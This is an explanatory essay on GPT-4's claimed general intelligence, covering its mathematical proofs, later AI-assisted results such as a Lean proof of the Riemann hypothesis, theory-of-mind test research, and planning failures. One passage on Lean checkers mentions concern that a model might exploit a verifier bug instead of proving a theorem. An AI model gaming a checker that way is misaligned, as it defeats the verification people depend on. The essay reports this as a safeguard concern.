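The Microsoft team judged GPT-4's proofs by reading them, since a proof in ordinary prose can't be tested by running it, as a program can. Outside readers disagreed about one of the proofs in the paper.

### A proof in rhyme

In the paper's first example, GPT-4 wrote a rhyming poem, as requested, proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. The best-known proof is more than two thousand years old. It starts by supposing that a list contains every prime. Multiplying all the primes on the list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so the primes that do divide it must be missing from the list. For example, 2, 3 and 5 give 31, a new prime. The first six primes give 30,031, which is the product of 59 and 509, two primes that were not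 on the list.

A blogger who reviewed the paper was unimpressed by the choice of example. He argued that the proof must appear many times in GPT-4's training data, so the model only had to turn existing text into verse, which it does easily. He thought a poem that didn't rhyme would have been harder.

This is a fair objection to treating the poem as evidence of mathematical ability. Putting an argument into verse without dropping a step still takes some skill, because the rhymes limit how each line can end. But that skill is mostly command of language, which the team already considered GPT-4's main strength.

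### An olympiad-style problem

The team also gave GPT-4 a problem in the style of the mathematical olympiads, which are very hard contests for school pupils. It concerns a function g, a rule that turns each number x into a number g(x). For every x, there is exactly one y such that

g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy

Call that y the partner of x. The only function that satisfies the condition is g(x) = x². It works because x² + y² ≤ 2xy is the same as (x − y)² ≤ 0. A square is never negative, so the only solution is y = x, and each number is its own partner. The hard part is showing that no other function works.

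Suppose first that g(x) > x² for some x, and let y be the partner of x. Then g(y) < y², because otherwise g(x) + g(y) would exceed x² + y², which is at least 2xy, and y couldn't be the partner of x. It follows that g(y) + g(y) < 2y², so y is its own partner. The number x is also a partner of y, because swapping the two leaves the condition unchanged. Since g(x) > x² and g(y) < y², x and y are different numbers. So y has two partners, which contradicts the problem's conditions.

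Now suppose that g(x) is less than x² for some x, and call the difference d. The first half of the argument showed that g(y) is never more than y². So for any y close enough to x that (x − y)² is no more than d, g(x) + g(y) is at most x² + y² − d, which is no more than 2xy. This gives x many partners, which the problem also forbids.

The team called GPT-4's proof correct, but it left out a step in the first half, which otherwise followed the same approach. GPT-4 wrote that g(y) had to be less than y² because the sum would otherwise exceed 2xy, without mentioning x² + y² or explaining why that is at least 2xy. It also wrote y in one place where it needed y*, its name for the partner.

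### Marking a proof by eye

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader called the step nonsense and the proof wrong. The reader pointed out that if g(y) is at least y², then g(x) + g(y) is at least g(x) + y², and it wasn't clear how to get from there to 2xy. After two other people supplied the missing algebra, the reader accepted that the proof was not wrong but still thought it incomplete. The reader also suspected that GPT-4 had written down the contradiction anyone would hope to find at that point, without being able to derive it.

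Both verdicts are reasonable, because they depend on what the marker assumes about the writer. When a good mathematician skips a line of algebra, other mathematicians assume he or she could fill it in. The Microsoft team made the same assumption about GPT-4. They could have tested it by asking the model why the sum exceeds 2xy.

The episode also shows how easily a careful reader can misjudge a short proof. The same reader noticed the opposite mistake in a published example from Minerva, an earlier mathematical model from Google. The example stated that the square of a real number is positive, which is false for zero, but whoever marked the example had accepted it.

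The reader suggested a better kind of test, in which a model must either prove a statement or find a counterexample. Each question would come in two versions, one true and one made false by a small change. In the olympiad problem, a tester could change "exactly one y" to "at least one y" and ask whether g(x) must still equal x². It need not, because g(x) = x²/2 also satisfies the new condition. A model that had learned only the general outline of the argument might claim the same contradiction, even though the new condition allows a second y. The marker would only need to check the verdict and the counterexample, and with enough pairs of questions, guessing would be easy to detect.

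Success on hard problems was also a poor guide to how GPT-4 would do on easy ones. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could solve olympiad-level problems and still make primary-school mistakes when adding two numbers. Ernest Ryu, then a mathematics professor, noticed something similar when he tried everyday problems on ChatGPT. He and Bubeck, by then both researchers at OpenAI, discussed this in an April 2026 episode of OpenAI's podcast, *What happens now that AI is good at math?* Ryu had asked ChatGPT to settle the bills after a camping trip on which three friends had paid for some 17 items, and to find a good hour for a call between Korea, Paris and California. He recalled that the models failed at such problems until some time in 2025.

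Ryu didn't say how many attempts he made, so this is only an informal report. But it affects how much one can conclude from the olympiad proof. A person who can find the function g can almost certainly split a camping bill, so an examiner wouldn't need to test that separately, as they would have had to with GPT-4.

### The test Bubeck proposed

Bubeck's preferred test, finding a proof that no human could find, avoids the worst problems of the other tests. A model can't have memorised a proof that no one has written, and the result doesn't depend on assumptions about human candidates. Bubeck thought it plausible that AI would one day pass.

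He also imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof would be correct, but no human could understand its concepts. He wondered whether mathematicians would think this was what they had wanted.

In December 2024 Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI, defended his optimism in a public debate called "Sparks versus embers" at the Simons Institute, a centre for the theory of computing in Berkeley. His opponent was Tom McCoy of Yale University, an author of "Embers of Autoregression", a study that traces language models' failures to their training in next-word prediction. According to the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), Bubeck had to argue that the current way of scaling up language models was enough to produce the new proof techniques needed for major open conjectures such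 as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

McCoy, who also spoke at the same workshop, argues in the abstract of *Understanding the abilities of AI systems* (2024) that researchers should compare a model's abilities with its training data to see whether and how those abilities go beyond the data. An unsolved conjecture makes part of this comparison easier because the training data can't contain the finished proof, though it may contain most of the proof's parts.

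Bubeck told the OpenAI podcast about a debate he had taken part in a year and a half earlier, which seems to be this one. He recalled that about 80% of the audience voted no at the start and that the room was split about evenly by the end. He said the doubters were "just so wrong in hindsight" because models were starting to do research-level mathematics only eight months later.

But the motion was specifically about whether scaling was sufficient, and in the same interview Bubeck called the question of scaling alone "a wrong framing". He said OpenAI had done a lot of other research in the meantime, and he couldn't attribute the improvement to any single element. This is a substantial concession to the other side. P versus NP was also still open at the end of 2026.

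### The Erdős problems

Ryu gave an early example of the research-level work Bubeck meant. He wanted to know whether Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a well-known optimisation algorithm, always converges. The question had been open for 42 years, and he had already spent more than 40 hours on it without success. He then settled it with ChatGPT in 12 hours over three days, correcting the model's mistakes and steering it towards approaches he thought were new.

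To pass Bubeck's test without such help, a model needs a problem that no one has solved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who wrote about 1,500 papers, left many questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks them on a website. When Bloom marks a problem as open, he means that he doesn't know of a solution, but one may exist in a paper he hasn't seen.

OpenAI's researchers tried their models on these problems in the autumn of 2025. In the first success, the model found an answer in a paper from an unrelated field that used different terminology and didn't mention Erdős. A colleague of Bubeck's then ran the model on all the open problems, and it found solutions to ten of them in the literature. When Bubeck announced this on social media, many readers took him to mean that the model had solved the ten problems itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly objected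 to how Bubeck had presented the result.

Bubeck blamed a misunderstanding, while The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* called the post misleading. The post resembles his earlier reasoning about the unicorn, when he was confident that nobody would have drawn one in TikZ. A search that connects two distant fields is useful to mathematicians, who might well have missed the connection, but it does not produce new knowledge in the sense he proposed in 2023. Bubeck said that by April 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal models had produced more than ten entirely new solutions to Erdős problems, good enough for top journals in the field.

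### Points one unit apart

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a more important result. About 80 years earlier, Erdős had asked how to place points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. With four points, a square with one-unit sides gives four such pairs. Pushing the square over into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five, because one diagonal is then also one unit long. The difficult question is how fast the maximum grows as points are added. Erdős thought he knew essentially the best arrangement, but an unreleased OpenAI model found a better one.

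Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, offers a useful opinion because he had been skeptical. In an earlier interview, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he said that models had not really solved problems requiring creativity. OpenAI asked him to help verify the new proof, and he called it the one interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote in a commentary requested by OpenAI that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to its standard. However, human mathematicians had to rewrite the proof to make it clear.

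The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* accepts that the discovery was historic but questions what it revealed about the new model. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public, to reproduce the result. He told it that a disproof was known, asked for a few profound ideas and had it develop one of them. If an existing model could do this with so little help, OpenAI's success might be due as much to a long search through open problems as to greater ability. The essay argues that companies should test their earlier models on the problem behind each discovery, as a control.

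This is good advice, although Ma's hint helped more than the essay suggests. Erdős's opinion may have led people to spend their time trying to prove him right, while a model told that he was wrong can search only for a better arrangement. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model's contribution was to make such discoveries easier, which is compatible with the older model's success.

### The Riemann hypothesis

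Bubeck's imagined example came true, in large part, six months later. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate, so the hypothesis matters throughout number theory.

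On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand.

The disputed step from GPT-4's olympiad proof makes a convenient small example of Lean:

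```
example (x y a b : ℝ) (ha : a > x^2) (hb : b ≥ y^2) :
    a + b > 2 * x * y := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

Here a and b stand for g(x) and g(y). The first two lines state the assumptions and the conclusion. The last line tells Lean to finish the algebra using the fact that the square of x − y is never negative. Lean accepts the proof only if it can build a complete chain of steps from the assumptions to the conclusion.

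A check like this would have settled whether the step was valid. It wouldn't have shown that GPT-4 knew why, because whoever translated the proof into Lean would have supplied the missing fact. Much larger proofs can also differ between their written and Lean versions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow did not correspond to its written proof. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it exists only as Lean code.

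Volunteers checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, so Alpöge's code could not have redefined a term to make the theorem easy. Several separately written checkers then accepted every step.

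The volunteers even had proofs about two of the checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why Breitner had written one of them, con-leche, shortly before. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen a model try this unprompted, but con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

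Human readers found a rival proof much more difficult. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it and reported them to Vakil.

### Who did the work, and who understands it?

The Riemann proof is a weaker example of a machine working alone than the unit-distance result. Alpöge spent months on it with Claude. By his own account, he thought of combining two techniques from a simpler setting and guided the model towards the right version of the main problem. Claude then went far beyond him, using areas of mathematics that he had not mastered. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted this with OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October 2026, most of which came from a single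 prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's help.

Bubeck was right that understanding would lag behind proof. Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. But mathematicians have not given up on understanding the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. Early readers recognised much of the material. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

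People could therefore disagree about how original the proof is. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A proof that combines so many known theories could well count as the second. Bubeck told OpenAI that nobody yet knew whether recombining existing ideas, with a little added reasoning, could extend human knowledge without limit.

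A great proof does not establish general intelligence either. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Bubeck expected the skill to spread to other subjects, because a long proof requires a model to stay consistent and catch its own mistakes, and because OpenAI's training methods were not specific to mathematics. Only tests in those other subjects can confirm his prediction.

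### What the later proofs say about GPT-4

Bubeck acknowledged at the time that GPT-4 did not pass his test, and what Claude and a later OpenAI model proved in 2026 does not change that.

The later results could still support the word "early" in the team's claim. If GPT-4 had the essential abilities in a weak form, and later models only became better at using them, it would be fair to call it a first version of what followed. Its attempt at the olympiad problem fits this account, since it had the right idea and left a gap in the working. But OpenAI had changed its methods as well as the size of its models, so the ability to do research may have come from something GPT-4 lacked. The Microsoft team had allowed for this when they suggested that progress might require a new paradigm.

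Testing older models, as The Intrinsic Perspective recommended, would help decide between these explanations. Xiao Ma's experiment traced the unit-distance result back one model, and according to the essay, nobody knows how much further back it could go. If GPT-4 could reach the result with modest hints, the case for continuity would be strong. If it failed even with generous hints, the important advance probably came after GPT-4.

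The proofs do show that Bubeck forecast well when he said in 2023 that machine discoveries of this kind were plausible. Shortly before Alpöge's announcement, Tao was still speculating that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

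## The stories about what people believe

The Microsoft team also used tests from psychology to find out whether GPT-4 had theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 study of chimpanzees, and psychologists have since devised dozens of tests for people. Most have short answers that are easy to mark, but researchers were still arguing in 2026 over what a right answer shows about a language model.

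### Sally's ball

The best-known test is the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the reader knows is false. In the version that van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues used in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), Sally puts a ball in her box while Anne watches. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the ball to her own basket. The question is where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The right answer is the box, because she didn't see Anne move it. The reader has to distinguish where the ball is from where Sally thinks it is, which children can usually do from about the age of four.

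A model could get this story right by always naming the first hiding place. Researchers guard against that with true-belief stories, in which the character knows the facts. If Sally had watched Anne through a window, for example, she would look first in the basket.

In harder versions, the question is what one character believes about another's beliefs. In one, Anne runs home from the park to fetch her wallet, and the ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving his truck from the fountain to the swings. On the way he meets Anne and tells her too, but Sally doesn't know that. When Sally hears that Anne has gone to buy ice cream, she will think Anne went to the fountain.

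### Bubeck's comparison with an adult

The Microsoft team moved classic stories of this kind into modern settings. For example, the box and the basket could become two folders on a shared computer drive. The plot stays the same, but it is harder for a model to succeed by matching the wording. The team also asked GPT-4 about people's intentions. They concluded that it had "a very advanced theory of mind" (quoted in Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*).

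In an interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck mentioned a recent paper that put ChatGPT at about the level of a seven-year-old, and said of GPT-4, "I cannot really distinguish from an adult." His example was an argument with his wife in which he hadn't understood what she wanted from him. He explained the situation to GPT-4 and asked what he should do, and the answer was so detailed and thoughtful that he felt he had learned something about her.

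This is weak evidence for such a strong statement. GPT-4 had only Bubeck's side of the story, and he didn't say whether his wife agreed with its interpretation of her. Its training text presumably contained a lot of advice about couples' quarrels, and good general advice can help even without an accurate idea of what a particular person wants. The classic story tests can't show adult-level ability either, because young children pass them.

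### Forty tasks

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested this more systematically. He gave a series of models 40 false-belief tasks and reported the results in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). Models from before 2020 solved almost none of them. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of children aged three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, which he compared to that of six-year-olds. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training.

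Kosinski later made the test much stricter. In the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), each task consists of a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and a reversed copy of each, for a total of eight. A model has to get all eight right, so one that guessed between two answers would pass less than once in 250 tries. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories by hand to keep the models from relying on memory.

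A June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of these tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and the older models solved none. The controls mattered, because a GPT-3 model from November 2022 also solved only 20%, although its predecessor had solved 70% under the looser rules. In many of the earlier successes, the models may have predicted a mistaken belief whether or not the character had one.

The jump from 20% to 75% is good evidence that GPT-4 was more general than earlier systems. But Kosinski matched GPT-4's score to those of six-year-olds in past studies, not adults.

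Van Duijn and colleagues gave the same stories to models and to 37 children aged seven and eight. Averaged over the original and rewritten versions, GPT-4 scored above the children on both the Sally's ball story and the ice-cream truck story. It did worse on the truck story than on the ball story. The children were at some disadvantage because two-thirds of the marks were for an explanation they had to type themselves.

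### Popcorn in a transparent bag

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, doubted that the models Kosinski first tested were keeping track of what the characters believed. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he changed details in two of Kosinski's stories in ways that should not have made them harder. He tested GPT-3.5 on the new versions and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next word.

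In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 answered both questions about the story correctly, giving a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag and 100% to "popcorn" as what she would see if she opened it.

Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic, and removed the sentence about Sam being unable to see inside. Sam must look at the bag to read its label, so she can see the popcorn and will realise that the label is wrong. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate".

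The model wasn't consistent about this. When the text continued that Sam was delighted with her find and loved eating a certain food, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported the opposite result, but later found that he had typed an extra space before a sentence, which was enough to make the model favour chocolate. This is also evidence that the answers were unstable, since no reader would change their mind about Sam because of the spacing.

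The other story is a version of Sally's ball. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark then moves the cat to a box and goes to work. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would expect to find the cat in the basket. It gave the same answer after each of Ullman's changes, although each change made that answer wrong.

| Ullman's change | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief |
|---|---|
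| The popcorn bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her to ignore the label | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

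The last result is the most damaging because the story contains no new objects or physical facts. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so a model that predicts he will look in the basket seems to have learned that characters in such stories look in the wrong place.

### How much should a failure count?

Ullman argued that his examples shouldn't be treated as a few outliers just because GPT-3.5 had passed most of Kosinski's original stories. A machine might answer a hundred easy multiplications correctly, such as 3 × 7, and then fail completely at 213 × 261. Its average would be above 99%, but it would most likely have memorised the easy answers without learning to multiply. He also thought testers should start by strongly presuming that a machine lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none.

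The argument depends on the altered story being easy for anyone who has theory of mind. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get 213 × 261 wrong in their head. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). They gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Ullman accepted the point in a later paper with Hu and Sosa, where they also noted that the models did significantly worse than the people. Failing one of these stories therefore can't prove that a model lacks theory of mind, but people's mistakes don't explain why the models did worse.

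The wording may have caused some of the trouble. Ullman's story about transparent containers still includes a sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. Readers tend to assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so this sentence suggests that John is about to make a mistake. Hu and colleagues give a similar example from the story of the transparent bag, which adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside. This is true of almost any closed bag, but a reader may take it as a hint that Sam has to rely on the label.

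*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) contains a passage in which Kosinski described Ullman's items as eight true-belief scenarios based on two of Kosinski's 40 tasks. They are therefore similar to the controls in Kosinski's stricter test, most of which GPT-4 passed. So GPT-4 did not always predict that a character would be mistaken when a story resembled Sally's. Ullman had not tested GPT-4, and it could still have trouble with particular alterations.

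### GPT-4 compared with people

Strachan and colleagues made the most careful comparison between GPT-4 and adults. They tested 1,907 people across all their experiments, including 250 on the main set of five tests, about 50 per test. They gave GPT-4 every test in 15 separate chats, mostly in April 2023. To reduce the risk that GPT-4 had seen the test items in training, they wrote new items for each test that was already public.

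GPT-4 and the people both had nearly perfect scores on the false-belief stories, new and old. GPT-4 scored higher than people at understanding hints and irony, and on "strange stories" about things like white lies and double bluffs. The irony result is especially hard to attribute to memory, because that test was not publicly available.

GPT-4 failed the faux pas test, which uses stories where someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful to Jill. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, instead of giving the expected answer, which is no.

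GPT-4's answer is literally correct, so the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every story right. It could evidently infer what Lisa probably believed but did not give a definite answer at first. Strachan and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's training against unsupported statements caused this. If so, the Microsoft team's early version, which had less of that training, might have given more definite answers.

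Llama 2, a model from Meta, shows that a high score can be misleading. It scored higher than people on the faux pas test, where the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers then wrote new stories in which the speaker's knowledge varied, and tried them on the models and another 900 people. Llama 2 hardly distinguished between a speaker who probably knew and one whose knowledge was unclear. GPT-4 did, and where the story gave no clue, it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses.

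This study is the best support for the Microsoft team's verdict. Bubeck's comparison with an adult was close to right on these tests, but it doesn't hold for theory of mind as a whole. *ToMBench* (2024) tested a wider range of abilities with newly written questions, and GPT-4 scored 75.3% against 86.1% for people. However, one version of GPT-4 did better than people on the false-belief questions, so the classic stories were among the tests most favorable to GPT-4 that the Microsoft team could have picked.

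### Recognising the ice cream

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) looked for exactly where GPT-4 went wrong with transparent containers. In one of its 14 stories, a transparent container in a freezer holds ice cream, but its label says "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted with her find. GPT-4 had to choose which of the two foods she loves eating. It chose correctly only 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the label must have strongly influenced its answers.

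The researchers then added one missing step at a time, and ran every version of each story 20 times.

| Wording of the story | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |

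Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so GPT-4 probably didn't fail because it misunderstood the word. It did much better when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. The controls in the last two rows of the table show that this improvement didn't come mainly from making the story longer or mentioning Anna's thoughts.

Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing more than matching familiar stories, but that it often failed to infer that someone who looks at something will recognise it. Keller and Eisenmann interpreted this as a gap in the model's knowledge of the world, since it had learned about transparent bags only from text. On that reading, GPT-4 could represent Anna's belief if it knew what she had seen.

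That is somewhat generous, because a story that says Anna recognises the ice cream almost states what she believes, and the model only has to rely on this rather than the label. Working out what someone knows from what they can see is also a large part of everyday theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment shows that GPT-4 could use a character's belief once it had identified it, but often failed to infer that belief from the scene.

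### The same answer by a different method

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean inferring the same mental states from a person's actions as a human observer would, or inferring them by a similar process. Kosinski and Strachan tested whether models give the same answers as people, while Ullman's alterations were meant to reveal whether the process is similar. GPT-4 could match people's answers on the usual stories and still compute them quite differently.

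Kosinski had argued that if a model passes the tests, either the model has theory of mind or the tests never measured theory of mind in people. Hu and colleagues reject this by comparing the tests to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If the animal touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good measure of self-recognition in animals.

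It is difficult to apply the stricter standard, because psychologists don't agree on what f is. One theory is that people have a rough model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and run it backwards:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

Suppose Sally is equally likely to think the ball is in the box or the basket, and that she goes where she thinks it is nine times out of ten. If she walks to the box, the probability that she thinks the ball is there rises from 50% to 90%. Some psychologists think people infer beliefs through this kind of calculation. Others think people imagine themselves in Sally's position, or read mental states more directly from what they see. Until psychologists settle how people work out what others believe, nobody can establish that a model does it the same way, though a test can still show that it doesn't.

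Hu and colleagues recommend several changes to the tests. A model may be right for the wrong reason, for instance by predicting that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen because forks are usually there. It may also have learned the answers to published items after failing them, so Hu and colleagues advise using openly available models that don't change. A model may also fail for the wrong reason, so testers should list everything else a story requires, such as physical reasoning or a good memory, and write control items for it. They should also measure how well people do rather than assume that people are always right.

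### Asking before persuading

In all these tests, the model takes no part in the events. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether it can change someone's mind. The model plays a persuader, who has to get another player to choose a particular one of three proposals. The other player is a scripted program that has its own likes and dislikes and lacks four facts about the proposals. The persuader may not lie but can choose which facts to reveal.

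In one example, the persuader wants the player, who dislikes fast development, to choose proposal A. The persuader can win by revealing that A would slow development and that C, the player's current favourite, would speed it up. Revealing everything would backfire, because B would also slow development and would increase public trust, which the player likes.

Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with several models at a persuasion game. One model was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. When the researchers showed the persuader what the other player knew and wanted, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When they hid this information, so that the persuader had to ask for it, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. The model seldom asked enough questions. It revealed 2.3 facts on average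 in its first message, while people revealed 0.5 and spent more of the message finding out about the other player.

The researchers concluded that people have a planning theory of mind and that language models lack it. The claim about people needs some qualification, since they won fewer than a third of their games and did no better when they could see everything. Many may simply have found the instructions confusing. The claim about language models may also be too strong. When the researchers gave o1-preview a fixed menu of options that included asking questions, it won 80% of 20 games with the information still hidden. It could evidently use the answers, but it rarely asked questions in open conversation.

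The original GPT-4 didn't play the game. The later GPT-4o won no more than 20% of games, even when it was shown what the other player knew and wanted. Bubeck's quarrel with his wife was closer to this easier version, because he had described the situation himself.

### What later models get right

Reasoning models can now handle most of Ullman's alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek's R1 on new stories written on the same principles, since newer models could have learned the published ones. The models usually answered correctly when a container with a wrong label was transparent, when the character had written the label, and when a friend gave accurate advice. Claude did better with its reasoning turned on than with it off.

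The models still failed on two kinds of story. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu should see the flower when he comes back into the room, but every model answered that he would look on the chest. In the other, the containers are transparent, and only GPT-5 earned partial credit. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find these stories easy because they picture the scene. But the models had little trouble with transparency when the story was about a label, and Claude's summary of its reasoning described the flower story as a classic false-belief task. It seems at least as likely that the models were repeating a pattern learned from the story of Sally's ball. The researchers didn't try these stories on people, who might have made some of the same mistakes.

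De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from other researchers that point to a similar pattern. On a reworded set of stories like Sally's, o1-preview was right about every false belief but only 36% of the true ones, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only false-belief stories. GPT-4o did better on true beliefs (80.5%) than on false ones (38.5%).

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has produced some of the clearest results above human level. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), it scored 25 percentage points higher than people on false-belief tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points lower than people. Another experiment, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested for the curse of knowledge, which is people's tendency to let what they know affect their judgement of what someone else believes.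 GPT-5 showed no sign of it, giving the character's mistaken belief a probability of about 100% every time, whatever information it had about the object's real location. This is a better answer than people tend to give, which suggests that GPT-5 doesn't reach its answers quite as people do.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried to infer how players reason from a long series of their choices. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the employee's expectations, so a good player had to consider how its moves would affect the opponent. The researchers fitted several mathematical models of reasoning to the choices. The 67 human players' choices best fitted a model in which players anticipate their influence on the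 opponent.

GPT-5 did about as well as people in this game. GPT-4.1, a later relative of GPT-4, did much worse at first, but it reached the human level when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before each choice. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to opponents of different sophistication and beat the scores of 184 people. This test is much harder than finding Sally's ball, because the opponent reacts and the model can't get the answer from a familiar story. However, the people had only three seconds for each move and might have played better with more time.

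## The failures in arithmetic and planning

The most revealing failures the Microsoft team found were on problems much easier than the olympiad question. In a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2023, Bubeck described giving GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asking it to change one number on the left to make the result 106. Changing the 4 to a 6 works, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer, as the computer scientist Cal Newport recounts in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*.

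### One number to change

Suppose the result of a similar equation, 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72, has to become 99, which is 27 more. Raising the 9 by one adds 4, raising the 4 by one adds 9, and raising either 6 by one adds 6. Of these amounts, only 9 divides 27 evenly, so the 4 has to go up by three, and 9 × 7 + 6 × 6 = 99.

A person tries out these changes before answering. GPT-4 might begin its reply with "Change the", and then it has to choose a next word that identifies which number to change. It chooses that word in one pass through its network, so the whole search would have to fit inside that pass. If it doesn't fit, the model still produces a word. If it writes that the first 6 should become a 9, that statement becomes part of its input. In ordinary text, an explanation usually supports the answer it follows, so the most likely continuation is a calculation that arrives at 99, although 9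 × 4 + 9 × 6 is 90. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that a failure "becomes part of its truth", and that GPT-4 would go on making mistakes to justify it.

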